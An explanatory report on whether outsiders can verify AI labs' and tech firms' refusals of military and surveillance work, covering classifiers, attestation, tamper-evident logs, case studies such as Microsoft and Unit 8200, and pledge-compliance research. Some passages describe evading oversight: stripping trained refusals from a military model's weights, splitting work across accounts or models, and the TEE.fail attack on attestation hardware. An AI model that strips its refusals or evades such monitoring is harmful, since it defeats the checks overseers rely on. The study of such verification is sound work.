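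A lab can learn more from an account's whole activity than from a single request. For example, 5,000 searches for home addresses in an afternoon suggest a surveillance program, even though any one of them would be unremarkable. Models that work as agents also leave more evidence, because a log of their actions can include which databases they opened. But a customer can spread the work over several accounts, or give the most revealing step to another company's model.

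### What cleared staff can catch

OpenAI also relies on people. It promises cleared engineers who work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop." People could not approve every request at high volume, though that phrase might suggest they do. In the example of a million daily requests, 20 reviewers who each read 200 exchanges a day would cover 0.4%.

Under the contract amendment that The Intercept obtained, the embedded engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and the military can send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer there may learn a project's purpose from a casual conversation, which no classifier could do. But the engineer is there to make the product work, probably needs the military's goodwill to stay, and could go to prison for describing secret operations to a journalist. An independent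 inspector with a right of access would be in a stronger position.

### Does cloud-only deployment exclude autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device itself, and this is true of some weapons. A drone that has to dodge obstacles or fly through jamming can't wait for a response from a distant data center. The Intercept cites an August 2026 New York Times report about fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software on Nvidia chips. Such software can be far smaller than the models OpenAI sells.

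But other weapons need only a data link. Suppose a drone sends a picture to a data center every ten seconds. A model there picks out a vehicle and returns its coordinates, and the autopilot flies the drone into the vehicle. A three-second delay hardly matters if the vehicle is parked. No person chose the target, even though the model ran only in the cloud. Jamming could defeat this drone, so an army might not rely on it against a well-equipped enemy, but many opponents have little ability to jam.

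A cloud-only rule would also not by itself prevent a military from using the model to prepare an attack. The model could write the drone's targeting software, label thousands of images to train a small onboard model, or draw up the list of targets that a swarm attacks hours later. The word "cloud" can also cover servers that work without an internet connection, which companies already sell and an army can install on a ship or in a truck.

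OpenAI cites its cloud-only deployment, safety stack and cleared staff, along with the contract and existing law, when it says of autonomous weapons that it is "confident that this cannot happen." A classifier would have a reasonable chance of detecting a drone that sends battlefield pictures all day, if OpenAI does run the classifier and someone acts on the alert. Even so, cloud-only deployment makes only some autonomous weapons impractical, so OpenAI's confidence is excessive.

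### Why testing the public model reveals little

Outsiders can't log in to a classified network to test the model there. Anyone can ask the public version of ChatGPT or Claude to plan a surveillance program and see whether it refuses, but the military may be using a different model.

Claude Gov has different guardrails from the public Claude. Anthropic trained it to work with classified material, which the commercial version may refuse to handle. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Ramasamy's sworn statement that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude Sonnet for the classified environment. The CDC's trouble with the commercial model is therefore not evidence that Claude Gov would refuse an officer's request.

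Reports about the other labs conflict. In February 2026, Albergotti wrote that OpenAI was offering the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform the same ChatGPT the public uses, with its standard guardrails, while Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. Axios reported around the same time that all three had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. Both reports could be accurate, because a lab can waive its written rules but leave the model's trained refusals in place. Neither report covers the classified service OpenAI agreed to provide at the end of February.

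FitzGerald and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions that veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote. Outright refusal rates reached 98.2%. The researchers considered the questions legitimate ones that a soldier might need answered, so a high rate is a sign of general caution about violent subjects. It does not show that a model would refuse to help with mass surveillance, which an analyst can describe without mentioning violence.

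The same researchers then applied a technique that suppresses refusals to a military model built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by only about 2%. A customer who holds the weights can therefore remove many trained refusals with little loss of performance. A public model's refusal is almost no evidence that a government version would also refuse.

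### What could a lab prove to someone else?

If a lab and the Pentagon both wanted to convince a skeptical outsider, cryptography could help them prove which model ran and that nobody had altered the records of its use, without publishing the model or the records.

To identify a model, the lab can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that holds its weights. An inspector on the classified network computes the hash of the file there, and if the two hashes match, the files are the same. Someone who can only send questions to a model can instead test whether its answers differ statistically from those of the original. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the answers from 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models with those from Meta's original weights, and found that 11 differed. This method doesn't need the supplier's help, but it requires access to the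 model, so only someone with a security clearance could use it on a secret network.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes to the records detectable. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so if someone deletes the analyst's request about area A, the later hashes no longer match. Once a day the operator publishes the latest hash, a string of 64 characters that reveals neither the prompts nor the number of requests. The Pentagon might reasonably refuse to publish a daily count, which could reveal a surge before an attack. An inspector who reads the log a year later can recompute the chain and check it against the published hashes. This method detects changes made after publication, but not requests that nobody logged.

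Attestation can help to close that gap. It uses a secure chip to produce evidence of what software a machine is running:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate that lets others check its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads, including the classifier and the logging program. That software then computes the hash of the model's weights.
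3. The inspector sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software that independent experts have examined.

If everything matches, the inspector has good evidence that the machine is running the declared model, the classifier and the logging program. The experts can also confirm that the software logs each request before answering it.

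Parts of this already work. Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for its phones. The phones send data only to servers that can prove they are running software whose hashes Apple has published. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests on a Llama model inside protected hardware. An auditor can trust the score without seeing the weights, and the model's owner doesn't see the test questions. A similar audit could give a government model 1,000 explicit requests for domestic surveillance and publish only the percentage it refuses. That would be far more informative than testing the public version.

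The hardware is vulnerable, however. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. They showed that stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's protections for AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which makes it less of a concern for phone users who trust Apple to guard its data centers. But a military customer may own the building that an inspector wants to check, and would then have that access.

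Even perfect attestation would prove only what ran, not why it was run. An inspector could confirm that a particular model, with its classifier on, answered the analyst's three requests on Sunday morning. The inspector would need the analyst's orders or the data broker's invoice to learn that the devices belonged to protesters, and the command's records to learn whether a person approved a strike.

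Attestation also covers only the machines the customer declares. If OpenAI's classifier blocked the analyst, the analyst could run the same requests on a downloaded model on another computer. OpenAI's log would be accurate and OpenAI would have kept its promise, but the surveillance would still happen.

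## How have outsiders tested such refusals in the past?

Outsiders have usually had to test company promises by comparing them with leaked files, contract notices and insiders' accounts, without hashes or attestation. The best-documented cases concern cloud storage and facial recognition, which companies were selling to armed forces and police before large language models were widely available.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

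Microsoft sells software, cloud storage and AI services to the Israel Ministry of Defense. Its standard terms of service prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. By early 2025, employees and reporters were alleging that the Israeli military used Microsoft's products to target people in Gaza, and the company opened a review.

Microsoft (2025) announced on May 15 that it and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms. They had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Microsoft conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds that other companies ran.

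On August 6, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific allegation. They reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence. According to the Guardian, the system began operating in 2022, and by July 2025 the Israeli military kept about 11,500 terabytes of data in Microsoft's Dutch data centers.

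Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling nine days later to run a second review, with technical help from a consulting firm. On September 25, the company's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The surveillance had gone on for about three years before reporters exposed it, and Microsoft acted 50 days later.

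Microsoft's reviewers reached this result from the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening any of the ministry's files. A cloud provider charges for storage and services, so it has to record how much each customer stores, in which data center, and which services the customer uses. Smith mentions evidence about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. The Guardian calculated that 11,500 terabytes could hold roughly 200 million hours of audio. A bill for that much storage can't prove that the files are phone calls, but office paperwork is unlikely to take up so much space.

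Much of this evidence was presumably already in Microsoft's records in May. The first review had asked broadly whether the technology had played a part in harming people, which can't be determined from an invoice. The Guardian's report gave the reviewers a unit, a type of file and a country to check. Smith said the newspaper's outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A company's announcement that it found no breach is therefore weak evidence unless outsiders know what it looked for.

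*Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, an account by the Quaker campaign group AFSC, also credits pressure from employees, shareholders and human rights organizations. The effect on the surveillance is less clear. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and, according to its sources, planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amnesty International notes that Microsoft still supplies the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

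An AI lab that can't read a customer's prompts could make a similar check if its cloud provider told it how many requests each account sent and when. A jump from 10,000 requests a day to 5 million would give the lab a reason to ask the customer what the requests were for, though it would not reveal their purpose.

### Google and Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract, went to Google and Amazon in 2021 and is worth about $1.2 billion. Google has described it as a commercial cloud service for civilian ministries, "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. Many readers would take that as a refusal to serve the Israeli military, and reporters have compared Google's description with the project's paperwork several times.

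| Question | Google's public description | What the documents contain |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses Nimbus? | Ministries such as finance, healthcare, transportation and education | A draft contract with the Defense Ministry, and tender papers that require two state-owned arms makers to buy cloud services through Nimbus |
| Which rules apply? | Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy | Israeli government papers that describe terms adjusted for the project |
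| Can Google cut off a user who breaks its rules? | Google's ordinary policies allow it | Contract terms that reportedly forbid Google to restrict Israel's use, even after a breach of those policies |

Time magazine reported on the draft contract in April 2024, writing that Google was to charge the Defense Ministry more than $1 million for consulting. Neither party had signed the copy Time saw. The Intercept published the tender requirements in May 2024 and the documents about adjusted terms that December. The Guardian and its two Israeli partners reported on the ban on restrictions in October 2025, using leaked finance ministry documents that included a final version of the contract.

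Outsiders had reason to doubt Google's description much earlier. When Israel's finance ministry publicly announced the project in 2021, it said that Nimbus would serve the "defense establishment" as well as the rest of the government, which was a more accurate description of the scope than Google's. Outsiders should read a customer's announcements, in the customer's own language, before filing a records request that could take a year.

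Google repeated its description when reporters showed it the evidence. The description may be literally true, because the words "not directed at" would still allow Google to sell an army a general service that wasn't designed for military work. But it is misleading because it lists civilian ministries and omits the one readers would most want to know about. The documents undermine the idea that Google had kept the military out or reserved the power to do so, though none of them proves that its technology helped to select a target or intercept a call.

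The disclosures have not led Google to end the contract. In April 2024 it fired dozens of employees who had taken part in protests against Nimbus. The digital rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon twice to ask how they were fulfilling their human rights promises, and reported after Microsoft's decision that neither had given a substantive answer. The contract may partly explain why Google and Microsoft responded differently. Microsoft said its relationship with the ministry was governed by its standard commercial terms, so it could switch off services. If the Guardian's account of Nimbus is accurate, Google gave up that right in 2021.

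### Amazon's moratorium and the FBI

Amazon sells an image analysis service called Rekognition, which can compare faces. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union published documents, obtained through public records requests, which showed that Amazon had marketed the service to police, including a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. On June 10, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology. It extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021.

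The sheriff's office in Oregon said at the time that it would stop using the service. That is better evidence than Amazon's announcement because it came from a customer that liked the product and was losing access to it. But it covers only one county, and Amazon did not say in 2020 whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies.

In January 2024, the news site FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition in its public inventory of AI uses. An executive order from December 2020 has required federal agencies to publish such inventories. According to the entry, the FBI was starting to use the tool to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information." The disclosure came about three and a half years after the promise, though the project seems to have been new.

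Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium. It said that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces and that nothing in the inventory indicated a violation. Amazon is right on the published evidence, since a program can find a rifle in a photograph without identifying the person holding it. The phrase "other identifying information" could refer to faces, but it could equally refer to a license plate or a tattoo.

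The promise had also become narrower. The moratorium in Amazon's service terms covers only police departments' use of the "face comparison feature" in connection with criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons. A lawyer could argue that the FBI is not a police department. The FBI project seems to breach the promise as the 2020 headline described it, but probably not the terms.

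Without looking at any FBI images, Amazon could come close to showing whether the bureau had used Rekognition to compare faces. Amazon charges for Rekognition by type of request, and its price list puts face comparison in a different group from labeling objects or detecting nudity, so it could count the FBI's requests in each group. Neither Amazon nor the FBI appears to have published such a count.

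### IBM's withdrawal and the Home Office

IBM made a broader promise two days before Amazon. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software and opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. News organizations widely reported that IBM was leaving the facial recognition business.

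In August 2023, just over three years after Krishna's letter, The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office to build a national biometrics platform. The reporters relied on a public contract notice, which said IBM would begin with fingerprint matching, then add facial matching for immigration officials and finally for law enforcement.

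IBM replied that the contract was consistent with its commitment. The platform compares a photograph with a database of stored images to help identify suspects, and IBM said the platform can't process video, which scanning a crowd would normally require. This is a fair answer to the charge of mass surveillance. A custom platform for one government is also arguably not a "general purpose" product.

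The best evidence against IBM is its own earlier comments. In September 2020 it told the US Commerce Department that "one-to-many" matching, where software searches a whole database for one face, was the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. The Home Office platform does this kind of matching. IBM probably kept the literal terms of its promise, but it went back to selling the kind of system it had warned about. It defended the contract and did not withdraw.

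Amazon and IBM could each defend itself by pointing to a qualifier in its refusal that most people had overlooked. An outsider who wants to test a refusal should record its exact wording on the day the company makes it, and ask the company then whether it covers the obvious hard cases. Once a reporter has found a contract, the company has a strong reason to choose the narrowest reading.

### Has the Pentagon stopped using Claude?

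The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led reporters to test the opposite kind of claim. A customer said it had stopped using a lab's model, and reporters tried to find out whether it had.

Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to plan strikes among other things, when the six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products began on February 27. Earlier, a senior official had predicted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that Claude would be very hard to disentangle from the Pentagon's systems.

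Reports from the spring suggest that the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's tools started unevenly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying on March 17 that it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic tools in use in Iran. Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told the defense publication Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. The tools did ordinary but important work. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* cites officials who said Claude summarized long reports and helped organize logistics data.

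On September 10, after the six months ended, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago." Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS on October 11 that Claude had "already been replaced." *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the substitutes.

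The Pentagon also said in October that it had stopped using Claude. Sources told the BBC that the model had still been in Maven days earlier. Both accounts could be true, because the Pentagon could have removed the last of it in those few days. But the BBC's sources contradict Michael's claim that Maven had moved off Claude months before.

The officials and the sources may also have meant different things by "moved." Stan reports that people who build applications on Palantir's software choose their own models. Palantir could have made ChatGPT the default in the summer and kept Claude available for anyone whose tools still depended on it. Michael could then say the work had moved while an analyst in one command was still using Claude.

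Each side's interests help in weighing its claims. Michael wanted to show that the military did not depend on a company he had called a risk. Sankar said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so an easy replacement was good advertising. The BBC's sources are anonymous, so their motives are hard to judge, but their account is consistent with a removal that had already missed its first deadline. The least reliable statement in the dispute is "months ago". Sankar's claim about October is more plausible, because by then the Pentagon had had seven months and several working substitutes.

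Anthropic can't resolve the matter, since it has sworn that it can't see how the military uses Claude. Palantir or the cloud provider probably could, by publishing the date of the last request that any Maven account sent to Claude. That date would reveal nothing about an operation, but it would not cover staff who use Claude elsewhere. One official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and finished work in 20 minutes at home that would take four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether the work at home was for the government.

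The answer matters because Maven is used to prepare large numbers of strikes. According to Sankar, preparing 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours, or about 14 seconds per strike. He insists that AI does not pick the targets, but a model in that process has some influence on many of them.

### How outsiders found out, and how long it took

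| Case | Channel of discovery | Time to discovery | Reply | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Leak, then a company review | About three years after the system began operating | No breach in May 2025, partial confirmation in September | Microsoft disabled some services |
| Google and Nimbus | Customer's announcement, then leaks | Same year for the military's inclusion, about three years for the draft contract | The project is not directed at military work | The contract continues |
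| Amazon and the FBI | Records requests for early police customers, official inventory for the FBI | About three and a half years after the promise | No violation of the moratorium | No known change |
| IBM and the Home Office | Public contract notice | A little over three years after the promise | The contract fits the 2020 commitment | IBM kept the contract |
| The Pentagon and Claude | Unnamed sources | Within about two months of Michael's claim | The Pentagon has stopped using Claude | The disputed period remains unresolved |

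The times are not strictly comparable. Microsoft's runs from the start of the surveillance system, while Amazon's and IBM's run from their promises, because outsiders don't know when those two companies first discussed the later work.

Only leaks revealed what a customer was doing with the technology, but they depend on someone taking a serious risk. Microsoft employees who leaked documents could lose their jobs, and people with security clearances risk prison. Leaks about classified work, where outsiders need them most, should therefore be rarer.

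Inventories and contract notices are safer and easier to use, but they usually show only that a relationship exists. A reporter who reads the FBI's entry, for example, still cannot tell whether the software compares faces. These sources also cover little military work. The Pentagon does not have to publish an itemized inventory of its AI uses, and the rules exempt intelligence agencies. Records requests reach further in principle, as The Intercept's lawsuit over the Pentagon contracts did, but the government can black out the parts that matter.

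Company reviewers have the best access because they can read invoices and emails that no journalist will see. Microsoft's two reviews suggest that this access helps little without a precise allegation to test. In these cases, the most productive sequence was a leak that supplied the allegation, then a review of business records that confirmed part of it.

### The breaches nobody finds

These five cases can't show how often companies break such promises. Reporters publish a story when they find a conflict but seldom when they find nothing, so someone who judged by the news would conclude that nearly every refusal fails.

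Dividing known breaches by the total number of promises produces the opposite error, because it understates the failure rate when some breaches are still hidden. Suppose companies make 100 promises and break 40 of them immediately, and each year outsiders discover a fifth of the breaches that are still hidden. After three years they will have found about 20, so the failure rate will appear to be 20% when it is actually 40%.

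The times to discovery are also biased low. In this example, a breach stays hidden for five years on average, but the breaches that outsiders find in the first three years stay hidden for less than two years on average. The three-year delays in the table are likewise probably shorter than the typical delay, because outsiders have not yet found the breaches that stay hidden longest.

Classified work makes the problem much worse. If outsiders find only 2% of hidden breaches each year, they will have found about two of the 40 after three years, so a clean record means very little. If an outsider starts out thinking it 50% likely that a lab is keeping its word, three years without a reported breach should raise that estimate to 66% at the higher rate of discovery, but to less than 52% at the lower one. The lab's own published statement raised the estimate by about as much as the lower rate does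 in the earlier example.

### A promise that passed an investigation

Investigators have rarely tested a promise and found it kept. One of the clearest cases where they did also involves Microsoft, Covington & Burling and surveillance in the West Bank.

In 2019 Microsoft's venture fund invested in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, which pledged to follow Microsoft's principles for the technology. That October, NBC News reported that a secret military program was using AnyVision's software to watch Palestinians throughout the West Bank. Microsoft hired a team from the law firm Covington, led by former US attorney general Eric Holder, to investigate.

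The team finished in March 2020, about five months after the report. It confirmed that Israel used AnyVision's software at border checkpoints, but concluded that the software did not power, and had never powered, a mass surveillance program in the West Bank. It could not substantiate a breach of the pledge.

This finding deserves more weight than Microsoft's May 2025 announcement because the investigators had a specific allegation to check. But Microsoft chose and paid them, and the companies published only a short summary, so outsiders can't judge whether the investigators saw the military's side of the system. Whether checkpoints count as mass surveillance also depends on the definition, since many Palestinians have to pass through them to get to work.

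Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in facial recognition companies. It explained that a minority investor does not get enough oversight or control over how a company's customers use sensitive technology.

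## How often do companies keep voluntary pledges, and what makes them do so?

Reporters mostly cover promises that fail, so a researcher who wants to know how often companies keep their promises needs a complete list and has to check every one. Several teams have done this for AI labs' safety pledges, and others have studied chemical plants and supplier factories. These pledges mostly concern safety or pollution, so the results apply only indirectly to refusals to serve a military.

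### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and scores all 16 companies on evidence available by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

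The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, while Palantir, through which the military reached Claude, scored 37%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit 17%.)

Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published themselves and gave a zero when they found too little, so their scores don't show that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company with excellent security that never discusses it scores the same as a company with none. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. The scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups,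 even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Some points took little effort to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no audio or image models. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them market those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The members include the largest developers, which publish more about most things, so the gap is weak evidence that joining improves a company's conduct.

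Newer evidence suggests that companies are documenting less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that transparency about foundation models, the large models behind most AI products, declined in 2025 after improving in 2024. A company that discloses less could therefore score lower today than in 2024, even if its conduct is otherwise unchanged.

### The Seoul pledge and the labs' safety frameworks

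At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. This promise is very easy to check, because outsiders can look for the published document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 20 signatories failed to publish one. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation group METR, names six companies with no framework. It lists IBM and Samsung separately, since IBM summarized its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Between 60% and 70% of the companies kept the promise, depending on whether IBM and Samsung count. By mid-2026, Mistral and the Chinese lab Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

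A company can keep the Seoul pledge with a document that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best passages from all 12 would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. The scores measure how much a document promises, not whether the company delivers. Stelling and her colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

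Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. The August version drops the outside tests and says xAI "may notify" law enforcement. An earlier draft also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final August version left the thresholds out. Google DeepMind changed "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" in a statement about its safety cases, and removed the names of three oversight councils. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They caution that a company can simplify a document while improving its practice, but if it gives no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it has done so.

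In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It argued that one company could not solve a collective problem by stopping alone. The explanation makes the change easier to judge, but anyone who had relied on the promise could no longer do so.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. The institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns are a reason to discount its letter grades, but anyone can check the changes in wording by comparing the public versions of the pledges.

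The index also says that the same four labs banned military applications and then reversed course between 2024 and 2026. This overstates the earlier bans, since Google's 2018 principles allowed a good deal of military work. But all four labs loosened their rules, and this is the statistic on AI pledges most closely related to military refusals. The four cases are not independent, because each lab that relaxed its rules made it easier for the next to do the same.

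In most of these cases the labs rewrote a promise and, as far as anyone knows, did not secretly break it. One exception is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. Outsiders should therefore ask separately whether a promise will stay in place and whether the lab will keep it while it does. Suppose a refusal has a 60% chance of lasting three years unchanged, and the lab has an 80% chance of obeying it if it does. The chance that the lab keeps its original promise for three years is then 48%.

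### What happened in other industries

After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, American chemical companies set up a program called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but at the time the program had no mandatory outside audits and no explicit penalties for falling short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members' plants with those of other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, allowing for size and type of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

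Companies that joined may have differed from the start, for example because they had a worse reputation to repair. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an industrial accident by about 69%.

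The two results are consistent if companies kept the part of the promise that served their own interests. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A promise to refuse a surveillance contract resembles the pollution codes, because the lab gives up revenue for the benefit of strangers. A lab is more likely to keep that promise if its staff would resign over a breach, since the breach would then harm the lab too.

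The UN Global Compact asks companies to respect principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption. Members must publish regular progress reports, and the UN can remove those that don't, but nobody checks whether the reports are accurate. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) followed nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 using ratings of their human rights and environmental records. Members improved on superficial measures, such as adopting policies, but did worse than non-members on costly ones. The ratings are an imperfect measure of conduct, but this pattern is what one would expect from a program that penalizes companies for failing to report but not for reporting inaccurately.

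Promises do sometimes change behavior. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to study American industrial facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record or had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

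Sanctions can make a company keep a promise it has already made, but a promise made only to escape punishment is weak evidence of the company's intentions. By that standard, a limit that a lab adopted before anyone demanded it deserves more trust than one it added during a scandal. Anthropic's two limits predate its dispute with the Pentagon, while OpenAI added its clearest wording on surveillance after a public backlash.

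### Who pays the auditor?

Outside monitoring helps only if the monitor reports what it finds. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when the same auditor had visited before and when the team had less training. Factories that pay for their own audits may also be better run, so this comparison alone can't prove that payment biases auditors.

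*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) gives firmer evidence, from an experiment with the pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations.

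This suggests giving less weight to any review that a lab commissions and pays for, as Microsoft did with its law firm's review in the Israeli cases. Such reviews deserve more weight when the reviewers publish their evidence, because others can check it.

AI labs have few monitors, internal or external. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies' frameworks a zero for internal audit. Anthropic had committed to a roughly annual outside review, but the review would cover only whether the company followed its own procedures. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

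### Who can punish a false promise?

Breaking a public promise is not in itself illegal in the United States. Someone has to show that a statement was false or misleading under a particular law, and each of these laws protects a particular group.

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Suppose a lab says it refuses domestic surveillance work when it has already signed a contract for it, and a woman pays $20 a month for the lab's chatbot because of that claim. The commission could call the claim deceptive. It would have a much weaker case against a lab that made the promise sincerely and later withdrew it in public.

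The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives the public about a pledge. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. The commission is also part of the government that buys the models, so it seems unlikely to sue a lab for breaking a pledge by working for the Pentagon.

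State law gives private citizens a limited way to challenge a company's public statements in court. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over Nike's statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, ruling that the statements could count as commercial speech. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. Since 2004, people who sue under the same California laws have had to show that they lost money or property. Someone who pays for a chatbot subscription might qualify, but a protester whom the model helped to track probably would not, unless the tracking also cost her money.

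Securities law lets buyers of shares sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement for a stock offering, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's move to go public therefore increases its legal risk for anything it writes there about its limits on military use. Lawsuits over other corporate statements generally require proof of intent or recklessness. Courts also tend to dismiss claims about vague ideals. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's ethics code, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that investors could not sue over the code because it was aspirational. A lawsuit over "we are committed to responsible AI" would probably fail for the same reason, but "we have no contract that permits domestic surveillance" is a statement of fact.

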